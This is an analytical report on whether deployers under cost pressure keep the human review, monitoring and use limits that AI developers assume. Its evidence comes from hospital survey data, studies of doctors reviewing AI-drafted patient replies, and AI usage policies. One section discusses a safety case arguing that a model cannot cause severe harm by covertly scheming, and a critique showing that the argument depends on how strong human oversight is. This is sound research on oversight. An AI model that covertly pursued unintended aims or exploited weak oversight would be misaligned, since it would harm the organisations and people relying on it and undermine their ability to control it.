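# Whether Cost-Pressured Deployers Keep the Safeguards AI Developers Assume

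## What developers assume deployers will do, and why a deployer might not

Organisations often use artificial intelligence that somebody else supplies. A developer builds the model or product, and a deployer, such as a hospital, an insurer, a social media platform or a software firm, uses it in its own work or service. The developer can test a model before release and train it to refuse certain requests, but it has no control over what happens in the clinic or the claims office afterwards. So when a developer argues that a system is safe enough to release, it usually relies partly on other people to check the outputs, measure how well the system performs and keep to the agreed uses. These are assumed safeguards, which the developer's argument or terms rely on but the deployer has to carry out and pay for.

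Deployers often adopt AI to save money or staff time, and having a person check every output takes both. Whether deployers under this pressure keep the safeguards is an empirical question. To answer it for a particular deployer, it helps to know exactly what the developer assumed the deployer would do and what the deployer stood to gain by doing less.

### Safety cases

The most formal version of a developer's argument is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace, car making and healthcare also use it, and interest among AI researchers has grown quickly since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

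A safety argument depends as much on the system's stated use and setting as on the system itself. Suppose a model invents a legal citation in one document out of two hundred. It may be safe enough as a drafting aid for a lawyer who looks up every citation, but the argument fails if a law firm lets the same model file documents by itself.

Safety engineers keep a system's safety case up to date from early design to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, when a developer tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong with it. They also warn of "paper safety", their field's term for a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. The focus on release matters more for assumed safeguards, because a deployer may fully staff its review desk at launch and halve the staff in the next budget round, and a safety case about the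 launch would not cover that change.

### An argument that rested on oversight

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. To cause such harm, they reasoned, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

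Phuong and colleagues used human employees to reason about how much stealth a model would need to sabotage a company. They argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from doing so, and that an AI under comparable oversight would therefore have to be about as stealthy as those few. Their claim about what a model can do thus depends on the level of oversight, and a much clumsier model could do the damage if oversight were weaker.

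Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) challenge this premise in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. These outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the published argument, with little contact with DeepMind. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. In the one on human oversight, they call the human baseline "asserted, not demonstrated" because the original paper promised threat modelling and examples, but they found only a short paragraph of analogy. Their examples pointing the other way include the trading firm Knight Capital, where ordinary controls failed in 2012 without anyone hiding anything. Faulty code sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

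Barrett and colleagues also doubted that an AI would get even ordinary oversight. The safety case did not specify who reviews what, who can refuse approval or how fast anyone can intervene. AI systems work faster than people and may produce more than people can read. Human reviewers get tired, run short of time and come to trust the AI. In one of Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. Barrett and colleagues also wrote that "economic and productivity incentives favour weaker oversight." A company that wants its agents to work quickly has a reason to widen their permissions and relax the approval steps.

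Google DeepMind's paper had already listed, among the possible flaws in its own argument, that economic incentives might lead the developer to oversee AI less strictly than it oversees people. Barrett and colleagues objected that the paper offered no organisational commitment or governance structure to counter the incentive. They suggested limiting the claim to a specific environment with specific oversight mechanisms, and treating the safety case as inapplicable wherever those mechanisms are missing. That seems logically right to me, to the extent that a developer can find out whether the mechanisms are there.

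The reviewers' point about incentives gives a reason to expect weak review at Google, but they did not measure oversight there. They also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as exploratory research. They add that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to one company.

The deployment in question was internal, so the developer was its own deployer. The doubt about incentives still arose, even though no contract or sales process stood between the people who assumed the oversight and the people who would have to pay for it. An outside deployer may never have read the developer's argument, and it has savings targets that the developer knows nothing about. But it may also answer to regulators and professional bodies that an internal research team doesn't deal with, which could give it more reason to keep the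 oversight.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

Most deployers will encounter a developer's assumptions in the terms of use long before they see a safety case. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from using its services for "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". OpenAI treats an action, decision, transaction or submission as high-stakes if it materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests. Its twelve example areas include medicine, insurance, employment, housing, credit and migration. The previous version covered only "high-stakes decisions". The broader term "actions" suits software agents, which can submit a form or move money without anyone making a recognisable decision.

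OpenAI's review rule sets no qualification for the reviewer and no minimum time, so a deployer could have a clerk click through four hundred cases a day and argue that it had complied. A separate rule on tools that give advice requiring a license does call for "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional".

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, is more exact. It requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation, with the authority to change it, before it reaches an individual as advice or takes effect as a decision. Under the policy, a qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. That person remains responsible for the result, and the individual concerned must be told that AI was involved. The requirements apply in eleven areas, including diagnosis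 and treatment, insurance claims, hiring and dismissal, and eligibility for public benefits. The earlier clause, as reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, required only that a qualified professional "review the content or decision" first. The addition of "meaningfully" and of the authority to change the recommendation seems intended to prevent token reviews, though Anthropic, too, sets no minimum time per case.

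The scope of these requirements has also changed. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) clarified that they applied when a model's outputs were consumer-facing, and not to dealings between businesses. The current text drops that limit and applies to anyone who uses the products to make a high-risk recommendation. It still excludes work that neither advises nor decides about a specific individual, such as a market analysis for a corporate client. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications. The trade journalist Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that seven broad high-risk categories became eleven narrower areas, and that automatically generated content for publication was dropped from the list. Because the business-to-business exemption still applied in early 2026, a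 company that skipped review in such work with Claude at that time did not violate Anthropic's review requirements.

Anthropic lets deployers act without review on certain recommendations that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. A mistaken approval costs mainly the insurer or agency, so it has its own reason to watch for such mistakes. It has less reason to watch for wrongful denials, which mainly harm the person denied.

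### Kinds of safeguard, and how they erode

Developers count on three kinds of safeguards. Human review means that a person checks an AI output or action and can change or stop it before it takes effect. Monitoring means repeatedly measuring how a deployed system performs in order to find faults. Restricted use means limiting the purposes, users or settings for which a deployer may use the system. For example, Anthropic bans using Claude to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice.

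Review, monitoring and restrictions on use cost money in different ways. The cost of review grows with the number of outputs, so a deployer that doubles its volume must double its reviewers or halve their time per case. Monitoring needs data and a few skilled people, and much of that cost stays the same whatever the volume. A restriction costs the deployer whatever it could have earned or saved by ignoring it, and that cost may not appear in any budget.

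Safeguards erode in three ways. In removal, the deployer drops the safeguard. In thinning, the deployer keeps it but gives it less time or fewer staff. In nominal review, a person still signs off, but the signature rarely changes an outcome. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this last form "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to judge independently. The article is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common the problem is.

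Review can become nominal, with reviewers approving nearly everything, even when they are well paid and have plenty of time for each case. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kasneci and Kasneci cite experiments in which people often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, and in which explanations from the system did not reliably prevent this. They suggest that the problem can grow with use, because each satisfactory answer raises the reviewer's trust a little, while severe failures may be too rare to lower it again.

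### The deployer's arithmetic

Suppose that a deployer counts only its own money. For each output, let *c* be the cost of a review and *e* the chance that the output contains a harmful error. Let *d* be the share of those errors that the review catches, and *H* the harm that one error does if it gets through. On average the review then averts *e* × *d* × *H* of harm per output. The deployer bears only a share of that harm, *s*, through compensation, lost customers or the work of putting things right. Patients, applicants and other outsiders bear the rest. Review pays privately if

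*c* < *s* × *e* × *d* × *H*

For society as a whole, review is worth its cost whenever *c* is below *e* × *d* × *H*. A deployer with a small *s* will therefore turn down reviews whose benefit to society far exceeds their cost.

In a hypothetical example, one output in two hundred contains a harmful error (*e* = 0.005), each error does $10,000 of harm, and the deployer bears a fifth of that harm (*s* = 0.2). The deployer can pay for either a careful review or a quick glance.

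| Per output | Careful review | Quick glance |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $6.00 | $2.00 |
| Share of harmful errors caught | one half | one quarter |
| Harm averted | $25.00 | $12.50 |
| Saving to the deployer | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| Deployer's gain or loss | −$1.00 | +$0.50 |
| Gain to everybody together | +$19.00 | +$10.50 |

Careful review has the greatest net benefit for everyone combined, but the deployer loses $1 on each careful review and gains $0.50 on each glance. It therefore keeps a reviewer but cuts the time spent on each case, which is thinning. A careful review averts $12.50 more harm than a glance and costs $4 more, so the deployer prefers it only when *s*, the deployer's share of the harm, exceeds 0.32. Between 0.16 and 0.32 the deployer pays for a glance, and below 0.16 it pays for no review at all.

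Cost pressure changes the other side of the inequality by making review more expensive. During a hiring freeze, an hour of a reviewer's time is worth more than the wage, because the reviewer could be clearing a backlog instead. If that raises the real cost of a glance from $2 to $3, the deployer drops the glance too.

A better model also changes the calculation, and the deployer may then be right to cut review. If *s* stays at 0.2 and the error rate falls below four in a thousand outputs, even the glance costs the deployer more than it saves. The careful review remains the best choice for everyone as a group until the rate falls to 1.6 in a thousand, so between those two rates the deployer abandons a review that people outside would want it to keep. Below 0.8 in a thousand, neither review is worth its cost to anyone, and dropping both is sensible.

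Automation bias lowers *d*, the share of errors that review catches. If reviewers grow so trusting that the $6 review catches a tenth of the errors instead of half, it prevents only $5 of harm. Dropping the review would then save money and reduce safety only slightly, although fixing it might be better still.

Real deployers seldom know *e* precisely, and they may learn *H* only after a disaster. Some will keep a review that loses money because the law or a professional code requires it, or because the people in charge think it is right. The inequality predicts the direction and strength of the financial pressure, but not whether a given deployer will give in to it.

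### Telling cost from other causes

When a deployer reviews less than its developer assumed, cost is one suspect among several, and each leaves different traces.

If cost pressure led a deployer to weaken human review, a budget cut, savings target, staffing limit or output quota should have come before the change, and a similar deployer without that pressure should have kept the safeguard. If the cause was automation bias, the rate at which reviewers caught errors would have fallen while staffing and time per case held steady. A poorly designed review would have been weak from the first day, because reviewers never saw the underlying evidence or had no power to overrule the system. If the deployer cut review because the AI had improved, it should be able to produce measurements of the error rate from before the cut, which would be much stronger evidence than a vendor's assurance.

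One cause can also worsen another. A reviewer with forty seconds per case will rely on the machine partly because the quota leaves no alternative, so what looks like automation bias is at least half due to cost. It helps to ask whether the review would have improved if the deployer had paid for more time.

Approval rates are poor evidence of how carefully reviewers check a model's outputs. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that reviewers who pass most outputs unchanged may be working with a very good model or may be approving outputs without really checking them. They propose recording the time spent per case and how often reviewers override the system, and planting known errors to see how many the reviewers find. Planted errors are the most informative because they measure *d* directly. If a deployer has not run such a test, the evidence has to come from the order of events, staffing records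 and the reviewers' own accounts.

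## US hospitals: testing and monitoring predictive models

Hospitals use predictive models to estimate which patients will deteriorate, return after discharge or miss an appointment. Most get at least some of these models from the company that supplies their electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. That developer has tested the model, but usually not on the buying hospital's patients. The hospital therefore cannot know whether the developer's accuracy figures apply to its patients unless somebody checks them there, and checks again as conditions change. Both checks evaluate the whole model, unlike a clinician's review of a single output, such as a drafted reply to a patient.

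In the US, hospitals are responsible for testing and monitoring predictive models, and they pay for the testing. A federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required health IT companies to disclose how they had validated their predictive tools and tried to reduce bias, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

### Why the developer's own test is not enough

Epic, the largest American supplier of health records software, offered hospitals a model that estimated each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) report in *Moving beyond the benchmarks* that a 2021 study by outside researchers measured the model's AUROC at 0.63, far below what Epic had advertised.

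AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of true cases a model catches against its rate of false alarms as the alert threshold changes. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. At 0.63, the sepsis model ranked the wrong patient higher in roughly 37 out of 100 such pairs.

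Bielick and colleagues attribute most prediction failures in healthcare to differences between the patients developers evaluate a model on and the patients hospitals use it on. A model's errors can also depend on equipment. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), includes a radiology study in which the false alarm rate varied with the make of the scanner.

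A predictive model can get worse after it passes its first local test. The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses an algorithm that estimates cancer patients' risk of death and prompts doctors to talk with them about their wishes for treatment and end-of-life care. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. It failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed. A routine check at Penn caught the decline, though late. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study of the decline, said that many institutions do not routinely monitor their algorithms.

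Monitoring a single accuracy score may not be enough. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which an AUROC-type measure stayed fairly stable while calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, worsened. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 per cent of the patients it gives a 20 per cent risk will fall ill. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm in the records if doctors act on it in time and prevent the predicted event. Retraining the model on those records could make it worse. Good monitoring therefore needs people who understand both statistics and clinical care.

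Tests for bias, which compare a model's errors across groups of patients, matter for administrative tools as well. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco found that a scheduling tool used ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict who would miss an appointment, and then double-booked those slots. When both patients came, each got less of the clinician's time. The health system chose to offer flexible appointments, telehealth and help with transport instead of double-booking.

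### How many hospitals test

The American Hospital Association sends an annual information technology survey to the chief executive of every US hospital. The person who knows most about the subject, typically the chief information officer, fills it in. The survey first included questions about predictive models in 2023, when 2,547 non-federal acute care hospitals answered, a response rate of 58 per cent. In 2024, 2,253 answered, or 51 per cent.

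*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that hospitals that did not respond to the survey were more often small, rural and independent. Analysts compensate by giving extra weight to respondents that resemble the missing hospitals. This corrects for size and location, but not for anything the association does not record. For example, an overworked IT department might skip both the survey and the model tests, and the weights would not correct for that.

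In the survey, hospitals report what share of their models they have evaluated for accuracy and for bias using data from their own hospital or health system. The 2024 questionnaire also covered evaluation or monitoring after launch. The federal health IT office, ONC, published the results for both years in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). The results cover hospitals with predictive models built into their records system, which were 66 per cent of hospitals in 2023 and 71 per cent in 2024.

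| Check | All or most models, 2023 | Some or few, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or few, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 17% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 29% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | not asked | not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

In 2024, 82 per cent of these hospitals tested at least a few models for accuracy, 74 per cent tested for bias, and 79 per cent (after rounding) did some monitoring after launch. The share that did any testing rose by only one or two points in a year. The larger change was that hospitals already testing some of their models began testing most of them. Huang and colleagues analysed the same surveys separately and got nearly identical figures. Monitoring cannot be compared across the two years because the 2023 questionnaire did not ask about it. The text describing ONC's chart mistakenly dates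 the monitoring figures to 2023.

Other published figures are lower, mostly because they count something different. In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers and reported that 61 per cent of model-using hospitals tested for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. Those numbers are close to ONC's 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, and well below its totals of 80 and 73 per cent for any testing. Comparing Nong's 61 per cent with ONC's 82 per cent for 2024 would therefore suggest a large rise in accuracy testing, when the share of hospitals doing any rose only from 80 to 82 per cent. Similarly, about half of the 56 per cent of hospitals that Nong did not count as testing for bias had tested some or a few of their models for it.

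Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, also used the 2024 survey but reported lower figures than ONC. They found that 65.6 per cent of hospitals tested most or all of their models for accuracy, 52.9 per cent tested them for bias and 53.3 per cent monitored them after launch. Their sample of 1,752 hospitals includes some that use predictive models without building them into the records system. ONC leaves these hospitals out. They make up about a tenth of model users, and Everson and colleagues think they have probably invested less in their models. If only a tenth to a fifth of them checked most of their models, that would be enough to explain the gap. Of the 1,752 hospitals, 47 per cent did all three checks on most or all of their models, and 33 per cent did none of the checks that widely.

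The 58 per cent figure for monitoring is the share of hospitals that monitor all or most of their models. A recent systematic review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, misreports it as the share that monitor any.

If ONC kept "don't know" answers in its base, as its notes suggest, only about 3 per cent of hospitals said they did no accuracy testing or no monitoring. That would mean nearly all the others that did not report a check did not know whether one had taken place, although the respondents were supposed to be the best-informed people in their hospitals. Three quarters of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating models. A hospital that does not know whether it monitors its models is little more useful to a developer relying on it to find faults than one that does no monitoring.

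### What counts as a test

The survey did not define an adequate test. Robert Califf, then commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration, said he did not believe a single American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, KFF Health News reported. Yet four in five model-using hospitals said in 2023 that they had tested at least some models for accuracy. Both statements could be true if Califf meant a rigorous study and the hospitals meant comparing last year's risk scores with what happened to the patients. Hospitals may also have overstated their testing because concern about biased algorithms was high at the time, according to MedTech Dive's report on Nong's study.

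"Monitoring" is just as loose. The survey question covers "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital could answer yes after a single check a month after launch. In the survey responses, monitoring is almost as common as accuracy testing. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), a trade report on a meeting of hospital IT leaders, says that committees and pre-launch validation studies now exist almost everywhere, but that it is much less clear who checks the same tool eighteen months later. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the survey responses, which could reflect single checks rather than continuing surveillance.

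Research on monitoring in practice is thin. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 1,214 records, of which only 18 qualified as empirical work on clinical AI after development. Only a few of those followed systems in live use, mainly in radiology and in rich countries. One team tracked a blood-culture model in real time and found that it stayed reliable although the clinical context changed. Another team changed the rules that route images to the software, and replaced a model, after monitoring revealed faults. These studies show that hospitals can sustain monitoring, but they are too few, and come from teams too interested in the subject, to establish how often ordinary hospitals do so.

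### What testing and maintenance cost

At Stanford, auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, according to Nigam Shah, the health system's chief data scientist, in the KFF Health News report. At an assumed $150 an hour, the labour would cost about $17,000, or $8,600 per model. That is a modest sum, but a small rural hospital may not have staff who know how to do the audit, as Stanford does.

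Cost per patient also depends heavily on size. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year that ran such an audit annually on one model would spend about $4.30 per admission. A hospital system with 200,000 admissions could use one audit for all of them, at about 4 cents each. The cheaper audit might also be worse, because results pooled from twenty hospitals can hide a model's failure at one of them. It would still count in the survey, which accepts data from the hospital "or health system".

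Large hospitals have a different problem because they use so many models. Mayo Clinic has more than 500 in various stages of deployment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 lessons from Mayo Clinic’s more than 500 AI models*. Giving each one Stanford's level of attention once a year would take around fifteen full-time staff. In August 2026, Mayo's chief AI officer said the costs of maintaining clinical AI were "far higher" than expected (Diaz 2026, *Mayo AI chief*). Maintenance normally also includes repairs, updates and connections to other software, so the remark does not show how much monitoring alone costs.

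The Becker's account of Mayo suggests that hospitals budget too little at the outset. Mayo, a rich institution, found this out only after it had built up a large portfolio of models. As far as the account shows, Mayo has not stopped monitoring its models in response. A dedicated team decides whether the evidence for a model is strong enough, who will own it and how Mayo will monitor it.

Hospital budgets for AI governance and safety look small. Advisory Board (2025) cites a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market research firm Black Book. The median hospital planned to spend 4.2 per cent of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget on AI governance and safety. The median was 6.8 per cent for large systems and 2.3 per cent for small hospitals. This is weak evidence because the sample is small and a budget share does not show whether the money is enough for the models a hospital runs.

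Even large health systems report a shortage of resources. In a 2025 survey by the Healthcare Financial Management Association, 18 per cent of health systems said they had a mature AI programme. Three quarters of those systems had annual net patient revenue above $1 billion, but only half said they had sufficient resources, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*.

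### Whether money explains who tests

Nong and colleagues found that local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a multi-hospital system or built their own models. They suggested that a hospital might not test because of cost, because it lacks technical capacity or a financial incentive, because it underestimates the harm, or because it believes nobody requires testing. Cost pressure may explain the link with margins, but testing also varied with many other hospital characteristics in ONC's breakdown by hospital type.

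| Type of hospital | Tested all or most models for accuracy, 2023 | The same, 2024 | Monitored all or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 38% |
| Member of a system | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Under 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 65% |
| Market-leading records vendor | 69% | 80% | 63% |
| Any other vendor | 53% | 52% | 49% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 48% |
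| Non-profit | 60% | 72% | 56% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 81% |

The national improvement came from hospitals in systems and from customers of Epic, the leading vendor. Independent hospitals did not improve. Their rate fell from 44 to 41 per cent, which could easily be chance because only about 170 of them in the 2024 sample used predictive models, but the gap between them and system members grew from 22 points to 35. Hospitals differ far more by system membership than by number of beds.

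For-profit hospitals report the most testing of any group in the table, although we would expect them to test least if pressure to make money led hospitals to skip tests. One explanation is that many belong to chains, where a central team can test a model once for all the hospitals. A chain may also make a single decision, and give the same survey answer, for dozens of hospitals, so the 222 for-profit respondents in 2024 probably represent far fewer separate decisions.

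Cost could still matter because of scale. The same audit is a trivial expense for a chain but a substantial one for an independent hospital, even if both have the same margin. Bielick and colleagues similarly argue that local validation needs money, expertise and enough patients for a meaningful sample, and that the hospitals with the least of these often serve the patients most exposed to a faulty model. A small hospital may never see enough cases of a rare condition to test a model, whatever it spends.

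The published regressions estimate how adoption of AI varies with a hospital's margin, holding size, system membership and vendor constant. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 survey. With other characteristics held constant, the fifth of hospitals with the highest margins were 13 percentage points more likely than the rest to use predictive models. Membership of a system added 24 points and the leading vendor 21. Everson and colleagues' rows on operating margins also concern adoption, but of generative AI, which produces text or images, so they are not evidence on testing. Money seems to help hospitals acquire AI, but these regressions do not address whether it also leads them to check it.

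A stronger test would follow the same hospitals through a budget cut and compare them with similar hospitals whose budgets were not cut. Neither ONC nor any of these research teams has done this, although the data may exist. Huang and colleagues had 4,055 yearly observations from 2,562 hospitals over two years, which implies that almost 1,500 hospitals answered twice. Researchers already link the survey to the cost reports that hospitals file with Medicare, the federal insurance programme, and those reports contain operating margins. A first study could use these data, though two years is a short time in which to observe many budget cuts.

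Many hospitals, especially independent ones, do not test or monitor most of their models, and these hospitals tend to have fewer resources. Nobody has yet shown that they once did so and stopped to save money. Some may never have had the staff to do it. Either way, a developer can reasonably expect a large hospital system to test its model, though it would be wise to ask for the results. It should not assume the same of an independent hospital.

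Bielick and colleagues propose that developers supply ready-made tools for local validation, so that purchasers don't have to do all the work themselves, and that governments fund shared infrastructure for it. They also question whether hospitals that cannot evaluate an AI system safely should use it. Keeping such hospitals from using AI would protect patients from untested models, but it would also deny useful models to small hospitals, some of which have the worst staff shortages.

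Hospitals are also adopting generative AI, which is harder to test than predictive models. Richwine and colleagues found that 77 per cent used it in 2025, more than double the share reported a year earlier, most often to write notes from recordings of consultations. A generated note has no risk score to compare with an outcome, so the usual accuracy measures do not apply. In the 2024 data, among hospitals that either used generative AI or planned to within a year, those that did all three checks on most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to have started using it than those that did only one. But 28 per cent of the hospitals that did none of the three were already using it. Richwine and colleagues do not report how many hospitals tested or monitored any of these tools in 2025.

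## Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

A hospital that never tests its models may still rely on a clinician to read each output before it reaches a patient. Researchers have studied this review most closely for AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. They have measured how many errors doctors miss and how much time the drafts save, and the two are connected.

### What Epic assumes

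Patients write to their doctors through Epic's portal, MyChart, about symptoms, medicines and test results. During the Covid-19 pandemic the volume of messages rose to 157 per cent of its earlier average, and it has stayed high. Epic responded with a tool that uses a language model to read the message and parts of the patient's chart and draft a reply. The clinician can start from the draft or a blank page, and should correct the text before sending it. More than 150 health systems and medical offices use the tool, which writes over a million drafts a month, according to MHAOnline's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors*.

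Epic set out its assumption about review in *AI Insight Forum Written Statement for Seth Hain* (Hain, 2023), which Hain, one of its senior vice presidents, submitted to the US Senate. He wrote that requiring clinicians to choose between the draft and a blank page keeps them "in the loop" and "ultimately responsible for the content". He counted the tool among Epic's "high-reward, low-risk workflows". But the requirement only makes clinicians choose where to start, and doesn't make them read the draft.

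Epic (2025) stated the assumption more flatly in an April product sheet: "Generated documentation is reviewed by clinicians before sending." The sheet also listed plans for AI agents that would answer patients' questions in live chat, where a clinician could hardly read each reply before it was sent.

Deployers describe the safeguard in much the same way. In an article by WashU IT (2026), a manager at Washington University in St. Louis, which uses the tool with the hospital group BJC, said, "Nothing goes out without review." WashU IT also reported that clinicians there answer about 95 per cent of patient messages within half a day. A health system can easily count fast replies, but it can count the errors its clinicians miss only if a patient comes to harm or somebody plants errors on purpose.

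Epic also sells the tool as a way to save time. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* cites pilots at Mayo Clinic in which nurses saved around 30 seconds per message, and projects that wider use there could save 1,500 hours a month. At 30 seconds each, that is 180,000 messages a month. If a nurse spends an extra half minute checking a draft, that message saves no time.

### The errors doctors missed

Biro and colleagues (2025) did plant errors. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave each of them 18 simulated patient messages with AI drafts attached. The doctors could edit a draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained a serious error, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

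- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Between 35 and 45 per cent of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. Others edited the text but left the error in, so for each draft, 13 to 15 doctors in total failed to correct it, epocrates reports. All but one doctor sent at least one error. The average doctor missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75 per cent called them safe to use.

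Some doctors edited a draft and still missed the error. A hospital that monitors such a tool by tracking how often clinicians change drafts would have recorded those replies as properly reviewed.

Review caught about one third of the errors, the share called *d* in the deployer's arithmetic. That share could be higher in a real clinic, because doctors may take more care with patients they know than with invented ones. It could also be lower if faulty drafts are rarer there than in the simulation, where they made up more than a fifth of the total, because people tend to become less watchful when errors are rarer. Biro and colleagues suspected that their participants had already become less attentive because so many of the drafts were sound.

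Every doctor in the simulation worked from drafts, so we don't know how many mistakes the same doctors would have made on their own. A tired doctor might mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without an AI draft. Some evidence suggests, though, that drafts change what doctors think as well as how they phrase it. In a 2024 *Lancet Digital Health* study described by MHAOnline, physicians who used AI drafts wrote replies that were similar in content to the drafts and more consistent with one another. The researchers judged that 7 per cent of 156 drafts would have risked severe harm if sent unedited.

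### How much time the drafts save

The largest time saving measured in published studies of live use is modest. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed the records system's activity logs for 75 staff at a large New York health system over ten months. Staff used about 19 per cent of the drafts. Turnaround was 6.8 per cent shorter with a draft. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds, which implies that a reply normally took around five minutes.

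The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that staff never answered. Mandal and colleagues estimated that reading a patient's message and the draft takes 135 per cent longer than reading the message alone. They could not tell from the logs whether staff had read the drafts they didn't use.

The tool can only save time overall if staff skip most of the drafts they don't use. As a rough calculation, suppose a message takes 20 seconds to read and its draft takes another 27. Out of 100 messages, 20 get a reply and four of those replies start from the draft, which saves 80 seconds in total. Reading the other 96 drafts would take 43 minutes. Staff presumably skip most of these, which does no harm if nobody sends them.

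Other hospitals found no saving at all:

- At UC San Diego Health, a study of 122 physicians, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, found that they spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and wrote longer replies.
- Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied a Dutch hospital where clinicians started from the draft 58 per cent of the time. Those who kept a good part of it wrote faster, but extra reading cancelled the gain.
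- In a five-week pilot at Stanford, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, found no change in the time spent reading, writing or replying.

Clinicians may well have spent longer reading because they were comparing the draft with the patient's message, as Epic assumed they would. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those before sending. This is evidence that they kept reviewing, at least while they knew that researchers were watching. The Stanford clinicians also reported less mental load and less emotional exhaustion, even though they saved no time. A hospital that wanted the tool for those benefits wouldn't need clinicians to review faster.

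Dartmouth researchers warned in a press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing a reply. Their study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), did not time clinicians doing either. They used nearly all of its 146,000 patient conversations to train models and tested the drafts on a few hundred messages, none of them live. A language model compared each draft with a clinician's own reply and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete.

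By this measure, the best models would cut editing by 25 to 26 per cent, and using another clinician's reply as a draft would cut it by 24 per cent. Much of the editing therefore comes from differences between clinicians, so the result is poor evidence that AI drafts are full of mistakes. It does suggest that the savings are limited. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guessed that a draft wouldn't help clinicians much unless they had to edit less than 30 per cent of it.

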